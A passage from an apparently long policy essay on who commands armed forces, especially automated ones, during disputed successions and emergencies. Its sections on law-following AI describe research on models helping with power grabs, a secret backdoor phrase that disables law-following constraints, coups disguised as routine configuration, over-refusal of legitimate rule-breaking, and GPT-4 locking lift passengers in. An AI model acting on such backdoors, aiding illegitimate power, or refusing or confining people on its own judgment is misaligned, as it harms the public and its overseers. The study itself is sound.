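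Directorio Legislativo's *Maduro's Capture* (2026) explains that the legal basis was Article 234, on temporary absences. The Tribunal held that Maduro was still president and that a kidnapping was keeping him from his duties. If it had found a permanent absence, Rodríguez would still have taken over, but Article 233 would have required an election within 30 days. Hernández's *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela After Maduro* (2026) argues that the judges disregarded the constitution so that she could stay indefinitely. Hernández served as Guaidó's special attorney general and is hardly neutral, but events have so far matched the prediction. In April Rodríguez passed the 90-day limit without any public vote in the legislature to extend her term, Newsday (2026) reported. In late October she promised elections but gave no date, and she was still acting president in mid-November,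 according to Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026).

Foreign governments again disagreed. The European Union declined in January to recognise Rodríguez. The United States restored diplomatic relations on 5 March and then told a federal court in New York that she was the "sole Head of State". Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026) notes that most Venezuelan lawyers consider her illegitimate, but that the president's recognition is conclusive in American courts. The article found no equivalent British statement at the time. Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026) reports that her government and the opposition agreed in August, after American-brokered talks, to seek the London gold together. Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026) reports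 that in late October she was still demanding the gold and the British ruling in the opposition's favour still stood.

### Slow answers and divided governments

Choi needed five days to certify a result, even with staff and documents already in place. Washington took two months to recognise Rodríguez formally, although it had worked with her from the start. The brigade outside the parliament would have to act before most foreign ministers had heard from their embassies.

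Designers would also have to decide whose recognition counts. If each government has one vote, many small states could outvote all of the country's neighbours and allies. If only allies count, whoever draws up the list partly chooses the winner. Relying on the UN General Assembly, which decides who may represent each country, might be more neutral, but the Assembly often postpones the decision. In 2021 an army coup overthrew Myanmar's elected government and the Taliban took over Afghanistan. *Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments* presents the two cases as signs of how obscure the law still is. The Assembly postponed deciding who should represent either country, which left diplomats from the fallen governments in their seats. An Afghan force designed to obey whichever government held the UN seat would have kept obeying one whose president had fled the country.

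### A foreign hand on the army

If Venezuela's army had obeyed whoever the United States recognized as president, it would have taken orders from Guaidó in 2019, and Washington could have replaced him as its commander by issuing another statement. Many Venezuelans might have welcomed Maduro's removal, given how he ruled. But a foreign power could remove an elected president it disliked in the same way, without sending troops.

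Recognition can also provide a legal excuse for an invasion. According to *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, governments in exile are regarded as competent to consent to foreign armed intervention against the people actually governing their country. A hostile state could therefore recognise a friendly exiled leader and accept his invitation to invade, and if the defending forces followed recognition, they would already be under his command.

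Moving the decision abroad does not remove the danger of capture either. Claimants could offer foreign governments oil concessions, military bases or debt payments in return for recognition. A president planning a self-coup could make these deals well in advance, while he still controlled the treasury and the foreign ministry, but his opponents would have little to offer except promises.

### Recognition as evidence

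Taft's approach to Costa Rica suggests a more modest use for foreign recognition, as evidence for a domestic arbiter to weigh. Its value depends on why governments gave it. Fifty governments recognised Guaidó, but the Europeans acted together and many others followed Washington, so these were far fewer than fifty independent judgments. Agreement among governments that usually oppose each other is stronger evidence. Russia, China and the United States all voted for the Security Council resolutions that backed Ouattara and Barrow, and in 2009 no government recognised Micheletti in Honduras.

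Choi's certificate was better evidence than any of these statements, because he had counted the votes. Before each election, a country could invite an outside body to do the same. That body would be entitled to copies of every tally sheet and would have to publish its count. If a court named a different winner, it would have to explain in its judgment why the count was wrong. The forces would still obey the court, so no foreign official could redirect them. Under this arrangement, Gbagbo's Constitutional Council would have found it harder to cancel the northern vote without a convincing reason.

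Governments may be reluctant to accept even this much. Côte d'Ivoire agreed to certification after a civil war, with UN peacekeepers already in the country, and a major power is unlikely to invite anything similar. An outside count would help only if the dispute is about an election. If the speaker in the invented case claims the presidency on the grounds that the president is unfit, foreign observers have no tally sheets to check, and the president's doctors may refuse them access.

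## The case for AI that judges the legality of commands itself

Courts, legislatures and foreign governments all have to get a message to the brigade, and a plotter can delay, forge or block it. An AI system that could interpret the succession law itself would not need that message. When the speaker's order arrived at 2:16 a.m., software on the vehicles would compare both claims to command with the constitution, the statutes and past rulings, and then obey the sender with the better legal case. It could do this in seconds without a link to the capital. A plotter could not threaten the software as he might a judge, or tempt it with promotion as he might a general. Testers could also try the system on thousands of invented crises beforehand, which they cannot do with a supreme court.

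In theory, an AI that judges the legality of commands itself would survive an attack better than the other candidates, because every vehicle can carry its own copy. It is much less clear that the AI would resist capture or that the public would accept its decisions.

### Loyal agents and henchmen

The main legal case for such systems comes from the article on law-following AI by O'Keefe and colleagues. They suppose that developers can build AI agents that loyally serve a principal (the person or body they work for), and ask what such an agent should do when its principal would gain from a crime. An "AI henchman" would commit the crime unless doing so would get its principal into trouble, while a law-following AI would refuse even if nobody would find out. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think AI models can now work from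 statutes and judgments in ordinary language. They care most about obedience to the core of constitutional and criminal law, and don't insist that AI obey every law.

Supporters of this approach prefer law to a developer's own ethical principles because democratic legislatures enact it and courts can settle what it means. Courts are less able to do so when the dispute is over which court or legislature is legitimate.

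O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following matters most in government, because existing deterrents work on people. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing by deceiving the staff, he might have nobody to sue, because the software is not a legal person, the staff didn't know, and the state may be immune. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a president ordering AI commandos to kill a rival. Human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. They suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first show that the agents follow the law.

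When command is disputed, the brigade's legal judgment is probably most useful for refusing unlawful orders, since it can do that without deciding who is president. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that a weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target endangers the allies relying on it. Choosing a commander is harder than refusing an order, because both claimants may give orders that would be lawful if they came from the real president.

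### Three ways to read a disputed law

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should work out what the law requires. It could use its own judgment, predict what a court would hold, or accept an official's reading.

An agent using its own judgment would weigh text, precedent and argument as a judge does. The article warns that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them, or find that the law gives no answer. In the dispute over whether the Speaker belongs in the American line of succession, a model trained to put the constitutional text first might accept the secretary of state as president, while one trained to respect early practice might accept the Speaker. According to Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, designers have to decide how the system should interpret the law, which jurisdiction's law applies and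 how sure the system must be that it is complying.

Models disagree even about much simpler rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude and asked five open models whether chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then tested the five most disputed rules, one of which told a model to "clearly prefer human control", on 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the models' answers, which is zero when the models are unanimous and highest when they split evenly. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement, though some methods had little effect on some rules.

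The figures come from older models judging chat, so they don't carry over to succession law, but the remedy may. Legislators who want automated forces to interpret the law should also specify how to interpret it. Shared rules wouldn't guarantee a correct reading, but they would make vehicles from two suppliers less likely to obey different presidents.

Predicting a court's ruling has the advantage of tying the agent to an institution people already accept. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do. The brigade could act on the prediction at once, and the judges could correct it later. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A correct prediction of *Luther v. Borden*, for example, would have shown only that the court would not choose between Rhode Island's two governments.

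A prediction can also be accurate for bad reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent must not count on bribing judges, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. They compare it to a US federal judge predicting how a state's highest court would rule, who may not base the prediction on the deciding judge's willingness to take bribes. In Malawi, where a banker tried to bribe the judges in the election case, a model that predicted he would succeed would also have predicted a win for the president. Designers could tell the model to predict what an honest court would do, but the more they idealise the court, the closer the prediction comes to the model's own judgment. Assuming an honest court also doesn't help if a president has lawfully filled it with judges who sincerely share his views.

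The method is also circular if the judges would recognise whichever claimant was in control, as Pakistan's judges did in 1958. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge might change how every law-following agent reads the law, and suggest randomly drawn panels instead.

The simplest method is for the model to defer to officials by looking up the government's legal opinion and applying it. This keeps thousands of systems consistent and leaves responsibility with people whom voters can eventually remove. But when command is disputed, those officials usually work for one of the claimants, as they would under Executive Order 14215.

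### The president's power to interpret the law

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress may require AI agents that would sometimes reject the president's binding interpretations of the law. A defender of presidential power could object that civilian control means little if each weapon interprets the constitution for itself. Supporters can reply that soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and that presidents need money from Congress to buy AI agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that such a law would be constitutional, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

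Congress could reduce the conflict by letting the president's interpretations of law bind the forces on every subject except his own title to office. The brigade would accept his reading of the law on defending the border but ignore his view of when his term ended. This would leave presidents nearly all the interpretive power they need to govern. Someone would still have to decide which questions concern title, and a president's lawyers would try to present questions of title as something else. For example, they might present an opinion that fraud had voided an election as advice on election law.

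### Following the best reading or standing aside

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about the arrival of very advanced AI, includes a short proposal that military AI should either follow its best interpretation of the law in a legally ambiguous power struggle or not take part.

How sure the model must be before it acts may matter as much as its method of interpretation. Suppose it thinks the speaker's claim is 55 per cent likely to be right. If it always follows its best reading, it will obey her, and in such cases it will pick the wrong commander about 45 per cent of the time, even if its estimates are sound. If it acts only when it is 95 per cent sure, it will make fewer such mistakes, but it will probably do nothing in most disputes serious enough to reach it.

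A high threshold also helps a claimant with a weak case. If he already has police around the parliament, he only has to make the question look doubtful to the model, perhaps with an opinion from his attorney general and a ruling from a friendly judge.

Forces that stand aside should still keep some systems running. They could go on defending the borders under their last undisputed orders while refusing orders from either claimant for new deployments at home.

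### What tests of AI models have measured

In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI models would help people abuse power. *The Dictatorship Eval*, which Hall published in March, tested five leading models on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. The requests included building surveillance systems and designing a court reform that would end judicial independence. AI judges scored each answer out of 5, and Hall counted a 4 or above as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

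At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to computer code that served an authoritarian purpose, such as fixing a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour. All five models complied almost every time, even though the code made that purpose clear. Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human raters, and notes that the test can't show what an insider with special access could make a model do.

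The coding result is the most worrying for automated forces because much of a coup could look like maintenance. A plotter could ask a software agent to update the list of valid command keys instead of ordering the brigade to install him as president, and the agent might treat the request as routine configuration.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else, compared with 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. This trend is in the right direction, but the models still helped with most attempts to take power from a society. This help may not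 all have been wrong, because the requests didn't specify any means, legal or illegal, and people often compete for power legitimately. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which a military system would presumably use.

Martorell and colleagues then changed details that should not have mattered. Models were slightly less likely to refuse a request to weaken someone when the target was from the United States or a US ally than when the target was from China or a Chinese ally. The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in a force whose orders pass through an automated staff.

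A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily judge better. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, April 2026) reports on 1,290 cases in which a user wants help breaking a rule. Some rules were sound and served as a comparison. In the other cases, the rule was unjust, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or the user had a good reason to break it. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests in these other cases. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, but even then in only 32.9 per cent of cases. An AI judge found that more than half of the refusals discussed the reasons against the rule, though human reviewers thought the judge was somewhat too ready to see such discussion.

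Only a dozen of these cases involved an illegitimate military command, so applying them to armed forces is guesswork. But an automated brigade that behaved the same way might recognise that a president's term had ended and still enforce his orders. Testers should therefore check what a model does as well as how well it explains the law.

Tests in military settings mostly concern the law of armed conflict, which governs whom and what forces may attack. In the 136 scenarios of *WARBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest compliance score, 92.0 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, scored 31.0 per cent. How often a model refused military requests revealed little about how lawfully it acted when it did respond. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) also found large differences among 21 models answering 519 prompts based on American military doctrine. In an older study,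 *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, and accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall does not claim that these results predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and developers have since released much stronger models.

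One of the main arguments for this arbiter is that each vehicle could decide for itself whether a command is legal when cut off from the capital. The gap between large and small models weakens this argument, because a vehicle on its own may have to rely on a small model.

None of these tests requires a model to choose between two plausible commanders. They involve help with a power grab, a rule that clearly doesn't deserve obedience, or a forbidden target. Pattison and colleagues deliberately removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, and a disputed presidency is likely to be such a case. A better test could borrow the *PowerBench* method of swapping identities. Testers would give a model one succession law and one set of evidence, then swap the claimants' names and parties and reverse the order of their messages. If the answer changed, the model would be responding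 to something other than the law.

### Knowing the law and knowing the facts

A model that reads the succession law perfectly has the same weakness as a fixed list, because it can't determine from the law whether the office is vacant. If a plotter sends it a forged death certificate, a fabricated video of a resignation or a false vote count, it will apply the law correctly to events that never happened, so the plotter doesn't need to corrupt its legal reasoning.

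He and colleagues describe a small example of the problem. They told GPT-4, now an old model, to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger had mentioned that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in for their own safety. The researchers use the case to show how ambiguous such rules are, but GPT-4 was also relying on hearsay from one passenger.

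People can deceive a human colonel too, but he can telephone a friend at the ministry, turn on the radio or send a driver to look. A model in a vehicle receives mainly what its network delivers, and the people who run the network may support one of the claimants. A more capable model should be better at spotting forgeries, but it cannot determine the truth if the evidence would look the same either way. The brigade would therefore still depend on certificates from outside institutions, though only to establish facts.

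### Who controls the training

Whoever trains the model largely decides how it reads the law, and so gains some of the power that this proposal takes from judges and generals. AI companies publish some of the principles they use. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. It also ranks whose instructions Claude should follow, with Anthropic first, then businesses that use the model, then individual users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this hierarchy, for instance by stealing the model, it should withdraw its help and stay passive, which is close to the *AI 2027* idea of standing aside. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the document for leaving it "extremely unclear" how far Claude may go when the hierarchy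 is illegitimate.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also has a "chain of command", which in the 2025 version set the order of precedence among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Martorell and colleagues note that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. These principles might lead a model to refuse a blatant coup. But neither company's hierarchy ranks a president against a parliament, so the brigade could not use either one to choose a commander.

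These principles also do not necessarily govern military models, since Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models. Abiri notes that the limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute came from a contract rather than the constitution. The public might never see the principles an automated brigade uses to interpret the succession law.

Training can also leave a political slant that no published document mentions. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned activity in China than when it concerned activity abroad or in an invented place. They were also reluctant to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. The study can't establish that Chinese regulation caused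 this, since developers also differ in their data and methods. Still, a military model could have a similar slant towards whoever governed when developers trained it. If the slant is in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), every copy will share it.

Someone might also tamper with the model. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the law-following constraints, and ask how anyone can know that an agent behaves as well unobserved as it does in tests. A plotter may not even need access to the model's training. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could consult regularly updated databases of the law in each jurisdiction, but whoever updates the database could then add a succession statute that parliament never passed. A government could freeze both the model and the database as soon as a dispute began, but then a genuine court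 ruling issued afterwards would not reach the brigade either.

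## Whether the power to declare an emergency can be separated from the power to use it

Most constitutions loosen the limits on a government during an emergency. The executive may be able to send soldiers into the streets, suspend rights or rule by decree. A claimant who can declare an emergency on his own authority therefore gains a great deal of power, whichever institution settles disputes over command. If the president in the invented case had declared an emergency five minutes before he ordered the roads closed, a brigade that would normally refuse to keep members out of parliament might have treated the order as lawful.

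Schmitt thought that whoever decides there is an emergency also decides what to do about it. Many constitutions instead have one body declare the emergency and another use the emergency powers. If this division works, an automated force need not rely on a declaration by the person who would gain those powers.

### The Roman dictator

The Roman Republic kept the two powers apart for about three centuries. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives for that year, appoint a dictator (Ackerman, 2004, *The Emergency Constitution*). The consuls chose him together or drew lots for the right to choose, but neither could name himself. They had good reason to resist, since the dictator would displace them. The dictator served for at most six months and could not have a second term. He had wide military and police powers but depended on the Senate for money and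 could not start an offensive war. Ackerman reports that none of the roughly ninety dictators overstayed or named another dictator as his term ended.

Those limits depended on soldiers being unwilling to follow a dictator past his six months. Sulla and then Julius Caesar revived the title in the first century BC, after each had taken Rome with an army personally loyal to him. Sulla held the office without a time limit, and Caesar eventually took it for life.

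*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes a neo-Roman model of emergency powers from a legislative one. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution lets someone take exceptional powers temporarily. In the legislative model, the legislature monitors how the executive uses such powers, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend them. Many modern clauses resemble the Roman dictatorship but omit its rule against naming oneself dictator, and they let the president both declare the emergency and run it.

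Ackerman admires the Roman system but wouldn't revive it. Modern voters choose experienced politicians to govern, and it would be odd to replace a leader like Winston Churchill with a temporary dictator just as a war got worse. He would keep the ordinary executive in charge and give other people control over how long the emergency lasts.

### France, the United States and Germany

| | France: Article 16 | United States: National Emergencies Act | Germany: state of defence |
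|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The president, after consulting other officials | The president | The Bundestag, by two-thirds, at the government's request |
| Who must confirm | Nobody | Nobody | The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | One year, renewable by the president | No fixed limit |
| Who can end it | The president | The president, or Congress by a resolution he can veto | The Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent |

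Article 16 is the closest of the three to Schmitt's view. It applies when the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments are under serious and immediate threat and government has stopped working normally. The president judges whether both conditions hold and then takes whatever measures the circumstances require. Defenders of such a broad power argue, much as Schmitt did, that nobody can foresee every threat.

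Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, in April 1961, after generals tried to seize power in Algeria. Ackerman thinks de Gaulle was right to do so, but notes that he kept the emergency going for months after the revolt had failed. Since a 2008 amendment, members of parliament can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions still hold, and after 60 days the Council reviews this on its own initiative. But the Council only gives a public opinion, so a force that obeyed the president would go on using emergency powers even if the Council thought the emergency was over.

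The American act, passed in 1976, doesn't define an emergency. A declaration lets the president use powers in other statutes, such as calling up military reservists, but he must specify which ones. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, so Congress had to change the act to let the president veto its decision to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The president can therefore usually keep an emergency going as long as more than a third of either house supports him. *Emergency Presidential Powers*, an article in a student law review, suggests considering alternatives to the act, including a constitutional amendment.

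South Korea's clause falls between these, since its president declares martial law alone but must lift it if the Assembly votes for that.

### Germany's state of defence

Germany's defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, but command passes to the chancellor in a state of defence. *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (2025), a briefing from the Bundestag's research service, describes the procedure. The government applies to the Bundestag, which must find that an armed attack on German territory is under way or imminent. The finding needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, which is at least 316 of the current 630. The Bundesrat must also consent. Command passes when the federal president promulgates the finding.

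The chancellor therefore can't take command by announcing that the country is in danger. He can ask for the finding, but he normally needs opposition votes to get it. Ending a state of defence is easier than starting one, because the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* sets no special majority for ending it. The two chambers must end it without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag while it lasts, and Ackerman notes that the Constitutional Court keeps its status and functions.

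If the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee of 48 can take its place and make the finding by the same two-thirds majority. Thirty-two members come from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength, and each of the sixteen states sends one from the Bundesrat. Ministers may not belong to the committee, but the government has to tell it about defence plans even in peacetime.

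Once a state of defence exists, the committee can take over the work of both chambers, but only if two-thirds of those voting find that the Bundestag can't meet in time or has no quorum. It can't amend the constitution, and its powers end as soon as enough members of the Bundestag assemble. Two-thirds of its members, or 32 people, can also replace the chancellor by electing a successor. Because this would change the commander of the armed forces during a war, anyone seeking control of those forces would have reason to target the committee.

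It matters who decides that parliament cannot meet. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes how the Serbian government banned gatherings of more than 100 people in March 2020, declared a state of emergency four days later, and argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the declaration. In Germany, a government that wanted to avoid the Bundestag would have to persuade a committee with no ministers on it that the Bundestag could not meet.

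Under Article 115a, as reprinted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, if armed force strikes German territory and the responsible federal bodies cannot make the finding at once, the law treats it as made and promulgated when the attack began. The federal president announces that time when circumstances allow. This provision covers only an actual attack, so a vote is still needed when an attack is imminent.

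For an automated force, this provision is the hardest part of the German system. Suppose missiles land at 3:00 a.m. and the forces' headquarters learns at 3:20 that parliament cannot act. The chancellor has legally been in command since 3:00, so any orders the defence minister gave in between came from someone who had already lost command. A sensible rule would let those orders stand until the chancellor changed them. (In peacetime a chancellor can have a disloyal minister dismissed, so a real dispute between the two is unlikely.)

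Schmitt could fairly cite this last provision as proof of his argument, which let the president both decide that an emergency exists and use the resulting powers. With parliament and the committee both out of action, the chancellor will in practice do both. But Schmitt's argument covered every emergency, while the German rules leave both decisions to one person only during an actual attack from outside, the rarest and most visible kind of emergency, and the Bundestag can take back control as soon as it meets.

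Domestic unrest falls under other articles. The government can send troops to support the police against armed insurgents under narrow conditions, but must withdraw them if either chamber demands it. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well the rules for one would work under attack.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly about terrorism. He thought terrorists could kill many people but could not replace the government of a mature democracy. He saw a larger danger in frightened politicians keeping emergency powers for good. He proposed that the executive should act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, or at most two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Each two-month extension after that would need a larger majority, rising from 60 to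 70 to 80 per cent.

In an invented parliament of 300 that is already sitting, with the percentages counted against all members and a first approval of two months, the timetable would look like this:

| Date | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None: the president declares alone | None |
| 8 January | 151 | 150 |
| 8 March | 180 | 121 |
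| 8 May | 210 | 91 |
| 8 July, then every two months | 240 | 61 |

The emergency lapses unless enough members vote to keep it, so there is no motion to end it that a president could veto. Ackerman expects the later votes to affect behaviour from the start, because a president who will need opposition support to extend the emergency has a reason not to abuse his powers early on. A governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the country's only saviour. Members who fear looking weak could vote for the emergency in the first panic and against it later, once they had shown that they took the threat seriously.

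The proposal fits a long war badly. Ukraine's parliament has renewed martial law many times since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, often with fewer than 360 votes, or 80 per cent of its 450 seats. Under a strict version of Ackerman's rule that counted vacant seats, martial law would have lapsed with Russian troops still in the country. Ackerman designed his rule for dangers that do not threaten the survival of the state, so the Ukrainian example doesn't refute it. But a force would need a separate rule for invasion, and leaders would then have a reason to call every crisis an invasion.

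An expiry date also fails if the legislature makes the emergency powers permanent. *Permanent Emergency* recounts how France's parliament let an emergency expire in 2017 after copying several emergency powers into ordinary law, including the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant.

### Do stricter clauses restrain governments?

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) compares the emergency clauses of 351 past and present constitutions. About 90 per cent of countries now have such clauses. In 1950, 59 per cent of them let the head of state declare an emergency, and by 2017, 81 per cent did. Over the same period, the share that required someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 per cent. Countries have thus tended to let one person decide first, while adding somewhat more supervision afterwards.

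They also scored each constitution from 0 to 1, where 1 gives the executive a free hand. Half the score measures how easily the executive can declare an emergency, and half measures the powers it then gains. Democracies and autocracies both averaged 0.31, so readers can infer little from a clause's wording about the kind of government that will use it.

Clauses that make it easier to declare an emergency seem to lead to more declarations after natural disasters. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found no such link for emergencies declared over political turmoil. This is discouraging, because a disputed command is political turmoil. Leaders who feel threatened may declare an emergency even when the clause makes it hard to do so.

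Governments may also avoid the emergency clause altogether. During the first wave of Covid-19, 99 governments had declared emergencies by 10 May 2020, but Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring one, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. If an automated force required extra approval only after a formal declaration, the rule would therefore miss some of the cases that matter. It would be better to base the requirement on what an order involves, such as putting troops around a parliament.

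Governments often break the rules too. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergencies as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because leaders ignore demanding procedures or because a longer procedure gives them more steps to get wrong. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead more common among democracies, and more likely where the emergency clauses were permissive. These studies don't show that adding an approver makes a government behave lawfully.

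The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020). It used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, 7 in 100 would decline under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

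It is hard to tell how much emergencies themselves weaken democracy. A riot or an attempted coup can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as one step in doing so. Lührmann and Rooney's earlier title compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly through populist politics and the growth of the state's repressive machinery, and that emergency powers are a less likely route.

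The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* shows how the harm can happen through case studies of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all once stable democracies. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government used two years of emergency rule to purge judges and civil servants and to hold a vote on a new constitution while opponents could barely campaign. Hungary's government repeatedly rewrote the emergency clauses themselves. Viktor Orbán's coalition had two-thirds of the seats in parliament for most of those years, so even Germany's threshold would not have stopped it. The Institute chose countries where democracy had declined, so its study can't show how often emergencies do harm. The Institute also notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

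Hungary also shows that giving the two powers to different institutions achieves little if the same party controls both institutions. Requiring a large majority that includes the opposition therefore matters more than which chamber votes.

### What a machine could check

Software can check most of the procedure from public acts, and a programmer could code Ackerman's timetable in an afternoon. The software can count members' signatures, check when the emergency lapses, and confirm that the person who declared it is not the person gaining command.

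Grounds for an emergency such as "imminent danger", "serious and immediate threat" and the German test of whether obstacles to a meeting are insurmountable all require someone to weigh evidence, some of it secret. An AI model could offer an opinion, but a claimant may control the reports it relies on. It would be safer for the software to check only that the right body had made the judgment. Legislators would then have to decide which body that is. In *Martin v. Mott*, it was the president alone.

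Some lawyers would prefer no elaborate emergency clause. Ackerman discusses Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who suggested that officials facing a catastrophe should openly break the law and then ask the public to forgive them. They hoped to keep bad precedents out of the law, and officials would risk punishment. Ackerman fears that open lawlessness would spread. The idea also suits automated forces poorly, because a machine that refuses illegal orders could not take part, while one that accepts them from an official who promises to seek forgiveness later would also accept them from a plotter. So automated forces probably need a written emergency clause more than human armies do.

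The clause could require a second body's approval only for powers used at home, since forces can shoot down incoming missiles under standing orders without anyone declaring an emergency. This would answer much of Justice Story's worry about delay in the face of an invasion. It would also limit what a plotter could gain by staging an attack or faking one on the sensors. The air defences would go on alert, but the brigade would still need parliament's votes before closing the roads around parliament.

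## Who commands while a leader's fitness is in dispute

A constitution can name the body that settles a dispute and still leave unclear who commands until that body decides. For example, Section 4 of the US Constitution's Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers a president who is unable to do the job and can't or won't hand it over. If the president contests this, Congress makes the final decision, but it may take three weeks, and the armed forces need a commander in the meantime.

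The original Constitution let the vice president step in when a president suffered an "inability", but it gave nobody the job of deciding when one existed. *What the 25th Amendment Is Really For* (Kalt, 2019) recounts that the legislators who drafted the amendment repeatedly discussed the 79 days in which Garfield lay dying and the months after Wilson's stroke, when neither vice president took charge.

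The amendment doesn't define inability either. According to the White House Transition Project's *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (2020), the amendment's drafters meant the term to cover a coma, a kidnapping and irrationality, but not unpopularity, poor judgment or impeachable conduct. Nobody has yet used Section 4.

### The procedure

The vice president and a majority of the "principal officers of the executive departments" start the process by sending Congress's two presiding officers a written declaration that the president is unable to discharge his duties. There are fifteen department heads, so eight must agree. As soon as they send the declaration, even before it arrives, the vice president becomes acting president, and the president loses his powers but keeps his title.

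The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, he takes his powers back. If they do, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it then has 21 days to vote.

The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house find the president unable to serve. If either house votes and falls short of two-thirds, the president resumes command immediately, even if the other house has not voted. The president also resumes command if the 21 days pass without a vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* explains.

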